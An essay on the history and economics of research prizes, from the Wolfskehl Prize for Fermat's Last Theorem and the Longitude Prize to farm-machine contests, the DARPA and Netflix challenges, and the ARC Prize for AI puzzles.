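People offered money for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem several times. In 1815 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced a gold medal worth 3,000 francs. According to Corry, the prize apparently brought Sophie Germain back to number theory after years of work on elasticity. But she wrote that she had been thinking about the theorem since long before the prize. Germain corresponded with leading number theorists, including Carl Friedrich Gauss, but had no systematic training and worked outside the institutions where they did their research. She was the first to work out a strategy for the general case, and others built on it until the 1980s.

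The Academy tried again in 1849. It rejected all 16 entries and eventually gave the prize to Kummer, who hadn't entered. The inducement prize had become a recognition prize for work Kummer had done mainly for another reason.

The largest offer came from Paul Wolfskehl, a German who trained as a doctor before studying mathematics. He left 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or about £1 million in today's money according to *27th June*, a page on the mathematics history website MacTutor. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced the prize in 1908. Times Higher Education's *Wiles plus Fermat equals a tidy sum* reports that more than 620 people claimed to have a proof within a year, and that the society received over 5,000 manuscripts in all. Spending an hour on each would have taken one examiner about two and a half years of full-time work. Edmund Landau, who handled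 the correspondence for a time, had a form printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave the manuscripts to students, who filled in the forms.

The prize probably prompted some serious work by professional mathematicians too, but that work contributed little to the eventual proof. Corry found that Philipp Furtwängler, Erich Hecke, Felix Bernstein and Georg Frobenius all first published on the theorem shortly after the announcement. Furtwängler wrote that the new interest in the problem had led him to publish results he was not yet satisfied with. These papers extended Kummer's approach, which Wiles did not use, and Hecke and Bernstein never returned to the theorem.

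The interest on the prize fund for Fermat's theorem may have done more good than the prize itself. It paid for leading mathematicians to lecture in Göttingen, as Rowe (2018) describes in *Poincaré Week in Göttingen, 22–28 April 1909*. In 1922 Niels Bohr used the lectures to present his ideas about atomic structure. David Hilbert, who headed the prize committee, joked that he could prove the theorem but didn't want to kill the goose that laid the golden eggs.

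According to Singh's *The Wolfskehl Prize*, Wiles was ten when he heard about the theorem and the prize. By then, inflation and a currency reform had destroyed most of the fund's value. Wiles received about DM70,000 (£25,000) in 1997, which can hardly have been his reason for spending years on the proof. The prize may instead have helped by making the theorem famous enough for a ten-year-old to come across it, though nobody can tell whether he would have found it anyway.

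### Prizes, grants, contracts and patents

A sponsor who wants a problem solved could also give a grant, sign a contract or rely on patents. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared these methods based on what the government and researchers each know. According to Williams, Wright found that if the government knows a project's costs and benefits as well as the researchers do, a prize or contract usually beats a patent. A patent holder can charge a high price, so some people go without an invention that would cost very little to supply. The taxes that pay for a prize also do some economic harm, but they are spread over many more people.

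Patents may work better than prizes when researchers know more than the government and the government must set the reward before it can learn what they know. With patents, inventors drop ideas they expect no one to buy, so the government doesn't have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) found that letting inventors choose between a reward and a patent is better than offering patents alone. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) gives an early example of such a choice. John Hyatt invented celluloid to win a prize for replacing ivory in billiard balls, but patented it instead when he realised it had many other uses.

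Nobody can patent a theorem, so a sponsor of mathematics has to choose between the other three. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, argue that a prize is most suitable when the sponsor can state what it needs but doesn't know which technology will provide it. The same reasoning applies when the sponsor doesn't know who can do the work. In 2025, for example, an exact statement of the Jacobian conjecture was easy to find, but few people would have guessed that the right person to fund was a mathematician working with Claude.

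| Method | What the sponsor has to know | Who pays for failed attempts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | the goal | the entrants | several entrants may do the same work, and all need money in advance |
| Grant | which researchers and proposals are promising | the sponsor | the sponsor can't get its money back if the work fails |
| Contract | the goal and who can reach it | depends on the terms | the sponsor may choose the wrong supplier |
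| Patent | very little | the inventor | high prices, and many discoveries don't qualify |

Williams reports wide agreement that prizes seldom suit basic research, because nobody can specify an unexpected discovery in advance. Mathematics is a partial exception, since many of its deepest questions can be stated exactly. But a prize for an open problem, like a benchmark, rewards answers to questions that people already know how to ask and leaves out most theory building.

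A sponsor can also reward an innovator with a contract to carry out the idea. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, show that when an idea still has to be put into practice, the sponsor should mainly reward the inventor of a valuable idea by favouring them for the contract, and use cash as a supplement. A theorem seldom leads to such a contract, so money and fame have to provide the whole incentive.

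Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found no consensus in economic theory about when to choose prizes over patents or grants. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that no single method is best in every situation.

### A simple model of a contest

A little algebra shows how the number of entrants affects what they spend. Suppose *n* equal entrants compete for a prize of *V* dollars, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. An entrant who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* can expect a profit of

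*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

One more dollar of spending raises the expected winnings by about *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² dollars. It pays to keep spending until this falls to one dollar. Since the entrants are equal, *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and so

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

All the entrants together spend *n* times as much, or *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a prize of $1 million this gives:

| Entrants | Each spends | All together spend | Each can expect a profit of |
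|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |

With ten entrants the total is higher, but each budget is much smaller. If all ten spend their $90,000 on the same approach, $810,000 of the total is spent repeating work. None of the ten could afford a problem that takes one team $150,000 of work, though both entrants in the first case could.

Duplication is less of a worry when entrants try different approaches. If each approach has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% with two entrants and 89% with ten. A sponsor should therefore want many entrants when nobody knows which approach is right, and few when everyone agrees on the approach and the remaining work is expensive labour.

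The result also changes if the entrants are unequal. If one of two entrants achieves ten times as much with each dollar, the formula gives spending of only about $83,000 each, and the stronger entrant wins about 91% of the time. Both spend little because the weaker entrant is unlikely to win even if it spends more, and the stronger one can stay ahead without spending much. A mathematician who expects an AI company to enter may reasonably decide not to compete.

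Entrants sometimes spend more in total than the prize, which never happens in this model. Brennan and colleagues cite a report that teams spent $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize, which rewarded the first private team to fly a crewed craft to the edge of space twice within two weeks. To explain that, *V* would have to include over $90 million of publicity, future business and enjoyment. Rethink Priorities' best guess is that a large prize attracts between two and ten times its value in private money, though it had not checked the figures behind this. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a more extreme case, since it cost far more than the prize, which the company did not seek.

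### The goal and the size of the prize

The sponsor first has to say exactly what counts as success. If it asks for too much, nobody may try. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia in poor countries. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents, give immediate results, and be simple enough for health workers with a primary education to use after two hours' training. Nobody claimed the prize. Williams cites the explanation that there were too many requirements, but the reward may also have been too small.

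If the sponsor asks for the wrong thing, it may have to pay for something useless. In 1992, a group of American electricity companies avoided this by making most of a $30 million prize for an efficient refrigerator depend on selling 250,000 of them. Whirlpool met the technical requirements but sold too few refrigerators, so it didn't get the prize.

For a conjecture, the sponsor has to decide whether a disproof counts. Singh writes in *Fermat's Last Theorem* that the Wolfskehl committee would have paid nothing for a disproof, but Rowe writes that the will also covered a counterexample. The ambiguity did no harm because the theorem is true. But a prize only for proving the unit distance or Jacobian conjecture would not have rewarded AI's most useful results on them. A sponsor can avoid this by publishing Lean statements of the conjecture and its negation, and having experts check both before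 anyone starts work.

A prize has to be large enough to make up for the chance of failure. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of drug development, where fewer than one project in five succeeds. If companies earn money only from their successes, each success has to bring in at least five times the average cost of a project. Similarly, someone with a 20% chance of winning would need a prize of at least $1 million to justify spending $200,000. A smaller prize may attract only people who would have worked on the problem anyway, and a larger one leads more people to duplicate each other's work.

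Even a generous prize doesn't help someone who lacks the $200,000. Williams notes that academics may be able to compete only if a grant or a company covers their costs in the meantime. Universities and other funders therefore often pay for the failures, so it is a little misleading to say that a prize sponsor pays only for success. A sponsor that wants newcomers without such support to enter can give small grants to promising entrants and keep most of the money for the winner.

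Entrants must also believe that the sponsor will pay. In 1763 the Society of Arts in London offered more than £18,000 in cash prizes, although its annual income was a little over £4,000. Khan (2016), in *Prestige and Profit*, suspects that the Society never expected to pay most of them. Putting the money in a separate fund, as with Wolfskehl's bequest, removes this doubt, but inflation may still reduce the prize's value.

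### One winner, several winners and intermediate prizes

A single large prize encourages people to try risky ideas, since second place earns nothing. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020, *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*) found in an experiment that a single prize led to more novel work than splitting the same sum among the ten best entries. But a clear favourite can discourage everyone else from entering. Brennan and colleagues suggest adding second and third prizes when most entrants think they have little chance of winning.

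The first proof of a mathematical result may have several authors. The Göttingen society reserved the right to divide the Wolfskehl Prize as it liked if several people contributed. This rule is flexible, but collaborators can't know beforehand how much they will get, so they may prefer to work alone. A sponsor now also has to decide whether an AI company can win and what share goes to the people whose published strategy its model completed, which is much easier to agree on before there is a winner.

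Intermediate prizes reward partial progress, which gives entrants some income before the end and lets the sponsor see how the work is going. Netflix, for instance, paid $50,000 a year for the best improvement while its main prize was unclaimed. Intermediate prizes work badly when the steps are easy to measure but don't lead to the goal. A prize for each new exponent in Fermat's theorem would have paid for a great deal of calculation, but no finite number of those results would have proved the theorem in general. For an open problem, it is safer to reward results that specialists would want even if nobody ever solved the whole problem.

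### Publication and secrecy

People competing for a prize have a reason to hide their progress. If one team discovers an approach is hopeless and keeps quiet, every other team may waste months on it. Williams cites several authors who think grants encourage more sharing than prizes do, which matters because shared early results are one of the main spillovers. Researchers also have reasons for secrecy other than prize money. Wiles worked alone and in secret for years when the Wolfskehl Prize was worth little, and the rivals in the Navier–Stokes race were arguing about credit.

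The simplest rule requires the winner to publish, but this reveals nothing about the failed attempts. A sponsor can also require publication for each intermediate prize, including the code and the approaches that didn't work. If it requires publication without paying for it, entrants will wait, because a rival could use their work to win. The Royal Agricultural Society of England, which ran contests for farm machines from 1839, let inventors inspect larger manufacturers' machines at its trials. Inventors could exhibit patented machines, and an 1851 law allowed them to show unpatented ones without losing the right to a patent (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, 2011).

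The Society of Arts was stricter and refused prizes to patented inventions. Khan found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas took out patents and ignored the prizes, so the Society mostly saw less valuable ideas. A ban on patents would do little harm to a prize for a theorem, but it might discourage companies from entering a contest for software.

### Deadlines and judges

Too short a deadline favours people who already have most of the answer, while too long a deadline ties up the money. The Göttingen society set the deadline for the Wolfskehl Prize at 13 September 2007, 99 years after the announcement, and Wiles collected the money ten years before that date. Few people in 1908 would have predicted that a proof would take so long.

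The sponsor should also say what happens if nobody has succeeded by the deadline. When no entry arrived on the set topic for the Steiner Prize of 1895, a German award for geometry, the judges split the money between two mathematicians anyway, according to MacTutor's *The Steiner Prize*. This rewarded good mathematicians but did not advance the topic. The Royal Agricultural Society did better in 1877, when none of the machines for binding sheaves worked well enough. It withheld its gold medal, repeated the contest the next year and gave the medal to an improved machine. Brennan and colleagues add that a sponsor can learn from a failed contest how close the entrants came and that the reward may have been too small.

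Judging costs money, and bad judges can ruin a contest. The Royal Agricultural Society's farm machine trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and the expense eventually forced the society to hold fewer of them. To discourage frivolous entries, it charged non-members a fee, which it refunded if the machine was really new. A former secretary of the Society of Arts complained that its judges applied idiosyncratic criteria and may have made some awards out of sympathy or friendship.

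To protect its judges, the Göttingen society set rules, printed in *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), that it would consider only work published in a journal or sold as a book, and would wait at least two years after publication so that other mathematicians could look for errors. The two-year wait was sensible, but thousands of unpublished manuscripts arrived anyway. The publication requirement also moved some of the work to editors. By 1911 one German journal for schoolteachers had published more than 111 proofs that it acknowledged were wrong.

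With AI, anyone can produce a plausible wrong proof in minutes, so a prize of this kind would now attract far more than 5,000 of them. A sponsor can screen out most of these by accepting only Lean proofs of a fixed statement. People would then have to read only the few that pass, to decide who deserves the credit and whether the proof is clear enough for others to use.

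## What studies of past prizes found

Sponsors usually offer prizes for things that many people already want, sometimes when a solution is close. Progress after the announcement might therefore have happened anyway. To measure a prize's effect, researchers have to estimate what people would have done without it.

One method, which economists call difference-in-differences, is to compare the change in a field that had a prize with the change in a similar field that didn't. Suppose a society offers a prize for ploughs but not for reaping machines. The year before, inventors took out 20 patents on each. In the year of the prize, they take out 30 on ploughs and 26 on reapers. Plough patents rose by ten, but reaper patents rose by six without a prize, so the estimated effect of the prize is four patents.

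The estimate is wrong if the society chose ploughs because it had heard about a promising new design. It is also wrong if the prize only moves inventors from one machine to the other. For example, there might have been 28 patents on each machine without the prize, and the prize might only have led two inventors to work on ploughs instead of reapers. The method would still give an effect of four, although the total is 56 either way. Inventors may also hold back a finished plough until the year of the prize, which makes delayed inventions look like additional ones.

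A sponsor could avoid favouring promising fields by drawing lots to decide which ones get a prize. None of the historical sponsors discussed here did that, but one unintentionally came close.

### Prizes for farm machines, 1839–1939

The Royal Agricultural Society of England announced its prizes about a year before each annual show. Brunt and colleagues collected the records of 98 shows, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, and matched them with more than 900,000 British patents. They counted patents in ten categories of machine, such as ploughs and dairy equipment. For 1853 to 1880, they also counted the patents whose owners had paid £50 to keep them in force beyond the third year. Owners renewed only between a quarter and a third of patents, so renewal is a rough sign of quality.

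In most years the society chose which machines to favour, and it may have picked fields that were already advancing. By the mid-1850s it had more entries than it could test, so in 1855 it set up a three-year cycle, with tools for tillage and drainage in one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops in the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. From 1856 to 1872 this cycle determined which machines could win. Inventions are unlikely to have followed the same three-year rhythm for other reasons, so these years are a natural experiment, in which the schedule assigned prizes almost at random.

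The table gives the estimated increases for those years, calculated from the study's coefficients. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Change in the prizes on offer | Entrants | Patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 12% | 0.8% | 1.5%* |
| One more gold medal | 144% | 16% | 23% |
| One more gold medal, with prize money unchanged | 11%* | 12% | 15%* |

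The last row holds prize money constant because the society often offered extra money in the same categories as its gold medals. This greatly reduces the estimated effect of a medal on the number of entrants. But in another version of the analysis, which also accounts for the previous year's entries and attendance, the estimated increase is still 89%. The medals probably attracted entrants, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

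For the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found clear effects on entries but none on patents. This is slightly odd because if the society had favoured fields that were already advancing, the estimates outside the rotation years should be too high, yet they are close to zero. This may be because the fixed cycle gave inventors more time to prepare.

On average, a prize covered about a third of the sale price of a single machine, so the money can't have paid for much development. Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes brought in 23% more entrants, but raising their average value did not attract more. Brunt and colleagues conclude that inventors mainly wanted the society's approval, which they could use in advertisements. Established manufacturers complained in 1855 that the prizes were an "undue stimulus to competition".

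Some estimates changed between versions of the study. In a 2008 draft, Brunt and colleagues reported that an additional medal of any kind was associated with 33% more renewed patents, or 20% to 21% more in the rotation years. In the 2011 version, the estimate for the rotation years is 18%, and the estimate for 1853 to 1880 is no longer distinguishable from zero. The surviving schedules, which cover 91 shows, list only 16 gold medals, so a few unusual years could strongly influence the results.

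### How much of the effort was new

Brunt and colleagues tracked repeat entrants to test whether the prizes only shifted inventors from one category to another. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 did so at least twice, and 95 of those changed category. A prize in a category did not detectably raise the odds that someone would switch to it. Patents by people who never entered the contests also rose, with 36% more renewed patents for each gold medal. This suggests that a wider group of inventors learned from the prizes which machines were in demand.

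These tests cover only agricultural machines, so they would not detect an engineer who gave up work on looms to build a reaper. They also can't rule out delays, because someone who finished a reaper a year early had a good reason to wait for the right show. Brunt and colleagues accept that such waiting could have inflated their results. In 1868 the society's journal complained that the cycle might make it wait two years before announcing an improvement. The fixed schedule makes it easier to tell whether prizes affected what people patented in a given year, but harder to tell whether inventions came sooner.

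Patent counts can also understate the prizes' effect. Fewer than a quarter of the entries had patents, even among the winners, so the counts miss most of the inventions the prizes might have prompted.

### Khan's more sceptical results

Zorina Khan reached a much less favourable conclusion about the Society of Arts in London, which refused prizes to patented inventions. Khan matched a random sample of about 2,500 of its awards from 1754 to 1850 with patent records. Only 14.8% of the awards went to things that could have been patented. Up to 1782, manufacturing and mechanics together received about a sixth of the money, although the Industrial Revolution was beginning. The society was still offering prizes for spinning wheels in 1795, decades after machines had taken over spinning.

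Khan also counted the patents that inventors had taken out by 1890 in the field of each award. The fields in which the society gave medals had significantly fewer patents than the others, though they should have had more if the society had been good at finding important areas. She attributes this to the rule against patents, which kept the most valuable ideas away.

Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) gives a more favorable interpretation of the rule. The society had little money and did not want to spend it on inventions that the patent system would have produced anyway. It rewarded inventions that saved lives but made little profit, such as a magnetic device that kept metal dust out of needle grinders' eyes and lungs. It also gave George Smart a prize for equipment that could replace the children who cleaned chimneys. If that was the society's purpose, successful prizes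 would have led to few patents. Khan's result is therefore poor evidence about whether the prizes were worth the money, though it does strongly suggest that the society did little for the main industries of the time.

*Inventing Prizes* (Khan, 2015) extends the argument to France and the United States. By 1820, a French society for encouraging industry had paid out only 41.6% of the prize money it had offered. Some of its prizes received no entries, which implies that they had induced nobody to try. Another French prize, of 100,000 francs for a cure for cholera or a way to prevent epidemics, remained largely unpaid well into the twentieth century. People who cite famous successes to argue for prizes tend to leave out cases like these.

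Juries often gave more weight to who the inventor was than to the invention. Fewer than 40% of Britain's most important inventors ever received a prize. An elite education doubled an inventor's chances of winning one, while training in science or technology made no significant difference. Khan also assembled about 20,000 entries from nineteenth-century American industrial fairs. Wealthier exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals, but the data left most of the variation in awards unexplained. Patents led to more inventions in neighbouring counties, but prizes did not.

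These results mostly show who won, and they don't show how much people would have invented without the prizes, because Khan had no comparison like the one the agricultural society's rotation provided. The fairs also judged exhibits that already existed, so many of their awards were closer to recognition prizes than to inducement prizes. An unfair jury gives inventors less reason to compete on merit, but unfairness alone doesn't show how large the incentive was. Khan mentions one study with the opposite result. Tom Nicholas found that non-monetary prizes in late nineteenth-century Japan increased patents and spread technical knowledge.

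### Why the two sets of results differ

Brunt and colleagues asked whether patents in a category rose when the agricultural society offered a prize for it, while Khan asked whether prizes went to important inventions and whether they helped to industrialise a country. A prize can easily increase the number of reapers entered in the next summer's show without visibly affecting the national economy.

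The two societies also had very different rules. An inventor could win an agricultural medal and hold a patent on the same machine, but the Society of Arts made inventors choose between the two. The agricultural society tested reapers at harvest time and measured the force needed to pull each plough, while the Society of Arts' committees had far more room for personal taste. Farmers could buy the machines that won agricultural medals, so a medal was useful advertising even when the cash award was trivial.

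Both sets of results could therefore be right. Together they suggest that prizes work better when they add to other rewards rather than replace them, and when the judges have an objective test. But the comparison is mainly between two societies that differed in many ways, so it can't show which rule mattered most.

### The Longitude Prize

Supporters of prizes most often cite the search for a way to find longitude, a ship's east–west position. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if the sun is at its highest above a ship when it is 3 p.m. in London, the ship is 45 degrees west of London. The difficulty was knowing the time in London after weeks at sea.

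In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. According to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), a skilled tradesman would have needed more than 600 years to earn that much. The clockmaker John Harrison completed a sufficiently accurate sea clock in 1759. He argued for years with the Board of Longitude, which administered the prize. Parliament paid him in 1773, but nobody officially won the full prize.

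Khan points out that people had worked on the longitude problem for more than a century before 1714. Spain, Venice and Holland had all offered large sums for a solution without getting one. Those failures are the nearest thing to a comparison group, and they suggest that money alone was not enough, contrary to the popular story that a large reward drew a solution from an unknown craftsman. Khan adds that a solution would have been so profitable that someone might have found one without a prize.

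The timing also doesn't suggest that the headline reward drove progress. The commissioners, acting individually, turned down over a hundred weak proposals and did not meet as a group until 1737, 23 years after the prize was announced. They met then to give Harrison a grant and kept funding him for three decades. Works in Progress argues that the board acted more like a modern research funder than a prize committee. Khan writes that Harrison waited 47 years for compensation and then received it from another source, but this overlooks the grants.

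The board's second solution was to work out the time from the moon's position among the stars. This needed accurate tables of the moon's movements, which the German astronomer Tobias Mayer produced. Mayer was born nine years after Parliament announced the prize, and contacted the British authorities only because his friends kept urging him to.

Burton and Nicholas (2017) are more positive in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*. Using data they assembled on the inventors of marine chronometers, they argue that the prize attracted some key people, that payments along the way helped fund research, and that patents encouraged inventors to publish their methods. However, in an earlier version, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (2015), Nicholas found that the timing of the board's payments had no systematic influence on new entrants or patents. Chronometer patents also increased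 after the board closed.

Part of the story's appeal is the board's supposed mistreatment of Harrison. Siegel (2009), in *Law and Longitude*, considered how a court might have ruled on the dispute and judged that the board had interpreted the law reasonably. Miotto and Pascali (2025), in *Solving the longitude puzzle*, estimated the chronometer's effects using differences in weather between sea regions, and argue that it changed ocean sailing routes and the growth of cities outside Europe. Such effects are a reason to want a solution, but they aren't evidence that the prize produced one.

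The record is most consistent with the £20,000 prize playing a modest role and the grants a larger one. But this is a single case, and no one can know what would have happened without the prize.

### What recognition prizes do to a field

A prize for past work can influence what other people study next. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 scientific prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown at almost the same rate in the ten years before the prize.

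The two groups began to diverge the year after the prize. Ten years after it, the prizewinning topics were ahead by these amounts:

| Measure | Lead over the matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists who stayed in the topic | 55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Highly cited scientists from across the discipline | 47% |

Growth was larger when the prize included money, was specific to a discipline, or rewarded recent research. Public funding does not seem to explain the difference. In a subset of 2,853 topics with American medical research grants, funding was about the same before and after the prize.

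Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal, with good reason. A committee of specialists may know that a topic is about to grow before the number of papers shows it. For example, if someone makes a breakthrough in May and wins a prize for it in September, the breakthrough may explain both the prize and the later growth. The gap would also widen if scientists moved from the matched topics to the prizewinning ones, even if the total amount of research stayed the same.

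Prize winners may become less productive. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared winners of the Fields Medal with similarly brilliant contenders. Both groups published at about the same rate until the year of the award, after which the medallists published less. They began to study unfamiliar topics, which took time they could have spent writing papers.

The medal goes to mathematicians under 40, so a decline in output after winning could affect many productive years. But the number of papers is a crude measure of the gain or loss to mathematics. A medallist who spends three years learning a new subject might solve a problem that its specialists couldn't. The comparison also omits any extra work young mathematicians do in the hope of winning, which could outweigh the later decline. There are also few medallists, and the committee may have chosen them over the other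 contenders for reasons that also affect their later work.

The two studies are compatible, because a topic can grow while its most famous researcher moves on. Both are better evidence that prizes change what people work on than that prizes increase the total amount of good research.

### How many people should compete

The simple contest model predicts that each entrant makes less effort when there are more entrants, although a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right idea. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani tested this in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), using data from 9,661 software contests. They found that additional competitors reduced everyone's effort but raised the chance of an exceptional solution.

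The loss of effort mattered more when it was fairly clear how to solve a problem, but when the best approach was very uncertain, the contest as a whole did better with more competitors. The main weakness of this evidence is that the programmers worked on short, well-defined tasks that the organisers knew to be solvable. Those tasks are very different from a conjecture that may take years to prove or turn out to be false.

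The data also compare contests with one another, so they can't show what people would have achieved without a contest. The same is true of Graff Zivin and Lyons's experiment on single and split prizes.

### Speed, direction and quality

The evidence that prizes change the direction of research is fairly strong. People entered when the agricultural society offered medals, scientists moved into topics after a prize, and many of the inventors who patented a machine in a prize year had not entered the contest. The agricultural and scientific records cover very different periods and kinds of work, so a quirk of one dataset is less likely to explain the pattern.

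The evidence about speed is much weaker. None of these studies measures how much sooner a solution arrived because of a prize. The farm machine results come closest, but they can't distinguish machines finished early from machines held back for the show. The increase in renewed patents is an encouraging sign about quality, but Khan's findings suggest that prizes can attract minor work when better rewards are available elsewhere.

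The farm machine results apply more naturally to contests in which AI systems improve on a score each year than to famous conjectures. Reapers could get a little better every year, and the society could reward the best one at each show, whereas a proof is either complete or not and may take decades to find. The search for longitude is a closer comparison for a famous conjecture, and there the grants along the way seem to have mattered more than the final reward.

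Two of Khan's objections should matter less in mathematics, where prizes don't compete with patents and Lean can check proofs, leaving less room for biased juries. But fame is still an incentive alongside prize money, and for an AI company, as for a Victorian plough maker, the publicity may be worth far more than the cash. If the comparison holds, a respected public list of solved problems might attract companies about as well as a million-dollar prize would, but nobody has tested this.

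A sponsor could now run a much better study than any of these by choosing 200 similar open problems, offering prizes for a randomly chosen half, and counting the solutions in each group. At the old rate of about 1% a year, each group would have produced about one solution a year without prizes, far too few to learn much from. But for the most-discussed problems, the rate has since reached 32% in six months. If prizes raised that to 50%, a trial of this size would have about a 75% chance of detecting the difference. Solvers might move from problems without prizes to those with them, so the sponsor should also ask entrants what they would have worked on without the prize.

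## What prizes achieved in AI and mathematics

Without a trial like that, evidence on prizes in AI and mathematics has to come from individual contests. Two of the best-known contests ended long enough ago to show what people did with the results.

### Driverless vehicles, 2004 and 2005

DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million in 2004 for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. Fifteen teams reached the final, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race 19 months later, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

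Stanley's lasers could measure the ground only about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for fast driving. Its software therefore recorded the camera's view of ground the lasers had found safe, then searched the rest of the picture for ground that looked the same. In 2006 the Stanford team explained the method in the *Journal of Field Robotics*, where several rivals also described their vehicles.

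David Hall, a loudspeaker manufacturer who had entered DARPA's desert races, later sold a spinning laser scanner. Most of the vehicles that finished DARPA's 2007 race through a mock city carried one. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, was already working at Google when he started its driverless car project in 2009, and several other former competitors joined him.

Driverless cars would almost certainly have come without the prize. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon computer steered a minivan for 98% of a trip across the United States while people worked the pedals, and DARPA had paid for such research since the 1980s. But better sensors and computers can hardly explain all the progress from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months. A shared test on a fixed date probably produced the result sooner, though some of the improvement must have come from having a second attempt.

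### The Netflix Prize, 2006 to 2009

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, wanted to predict how many stars a customer would give a film. In October 2006 it offered $1 million to the first team to cut its own system's typical error by 10%, from about 0.95 stars to 0.86. It also released 100 million ratings by 480,000 customers for entrants to use.

Within three months, a competitor using the name Simon Funk explained one of the most useful methods, matrix factorisation, on a blog. The software gives each film and each customer a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. If a film has the numbers 0.9 and −0.2 and a customer has 1.0 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8 stars above average. The software adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings, without anyone deciding what each number means. Matrix factorisation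 became a standard way to recommend products.

After a year, a team from AT&T had reached 8.43% by blending 107 methods. The remaining 1.6 points took nearly two more years, and the winners submitted their entry about 20 minutes before a rival team with the same score. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2012 that the company had adopted two methods from the first year's blend but never the winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of installing it. Netflix had also moved to streaming, where it could see what people watched.

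Netflix therefore paid $50,000, the first year's progress prize, for most of what it used, although the $1 million prize presumably helped attract the team. Researchers had used similar methods before the contest, so someone would probably have applied them to film ratings on this scale eventually. The data may have mattered more than the money, since academics had never had nearly as many ratings to work with. However, two researchers used public film reviews to identify some of the anonymous customers in the released data. Customers sued, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010.

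### The ARC Prize

François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize in 2024 to reward progress on Chollet's puzzles. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public without any training.

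The prize pays only for methods that others can copy. ARC Prize's 2026 rules required entrants, before receiving an official score, to release their code under a licence that lets anyone use it. Entries also had to run without internet access, which excluded models like GPT and Claude that are available only online. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the computing limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

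In 2024 the best score on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, according to ARC Prize (2024). MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, chose not to publish its code, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. The organisers also knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had switched to working on the puzzles. This is the sponsor's own account, and it leaves out what other work the startups gave up.

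The ARChitects used test-time training. A model normally stops learning before anyone uses it, but their software makes many variants of a puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains the model on them before it answers. The 2025 winners built on the published code and added many artificial puzzles. NVIDIA, whose staff built the winning entry, reports that it scored 24% on the harder second version at 20 cents a puzzle, using a model with only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) combined that entry with their own system, which contains no neural network, and reached 31.5%.

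The 2026 contest drew 8,466 teams. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results, which were announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed the target of 85%. ARC Prize had promised a $150,000 bonus to the first team to pass it (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*), but the four teams shared the bonus. The organisers paid out nearly $1 million in all, including about $450,000 to Chen. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, the version with unfamiliar games.

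The table compares the best contest entries with commercial models.

| Year and version | Best contest entry | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | over 75% (OpenAI's o3-preview) |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | 31% (Gemini 3 Pro), or 54% with an added harness |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 91.3% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | 72.6% | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) in the standard harness; 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) with one that carries its reasoning from move to move |

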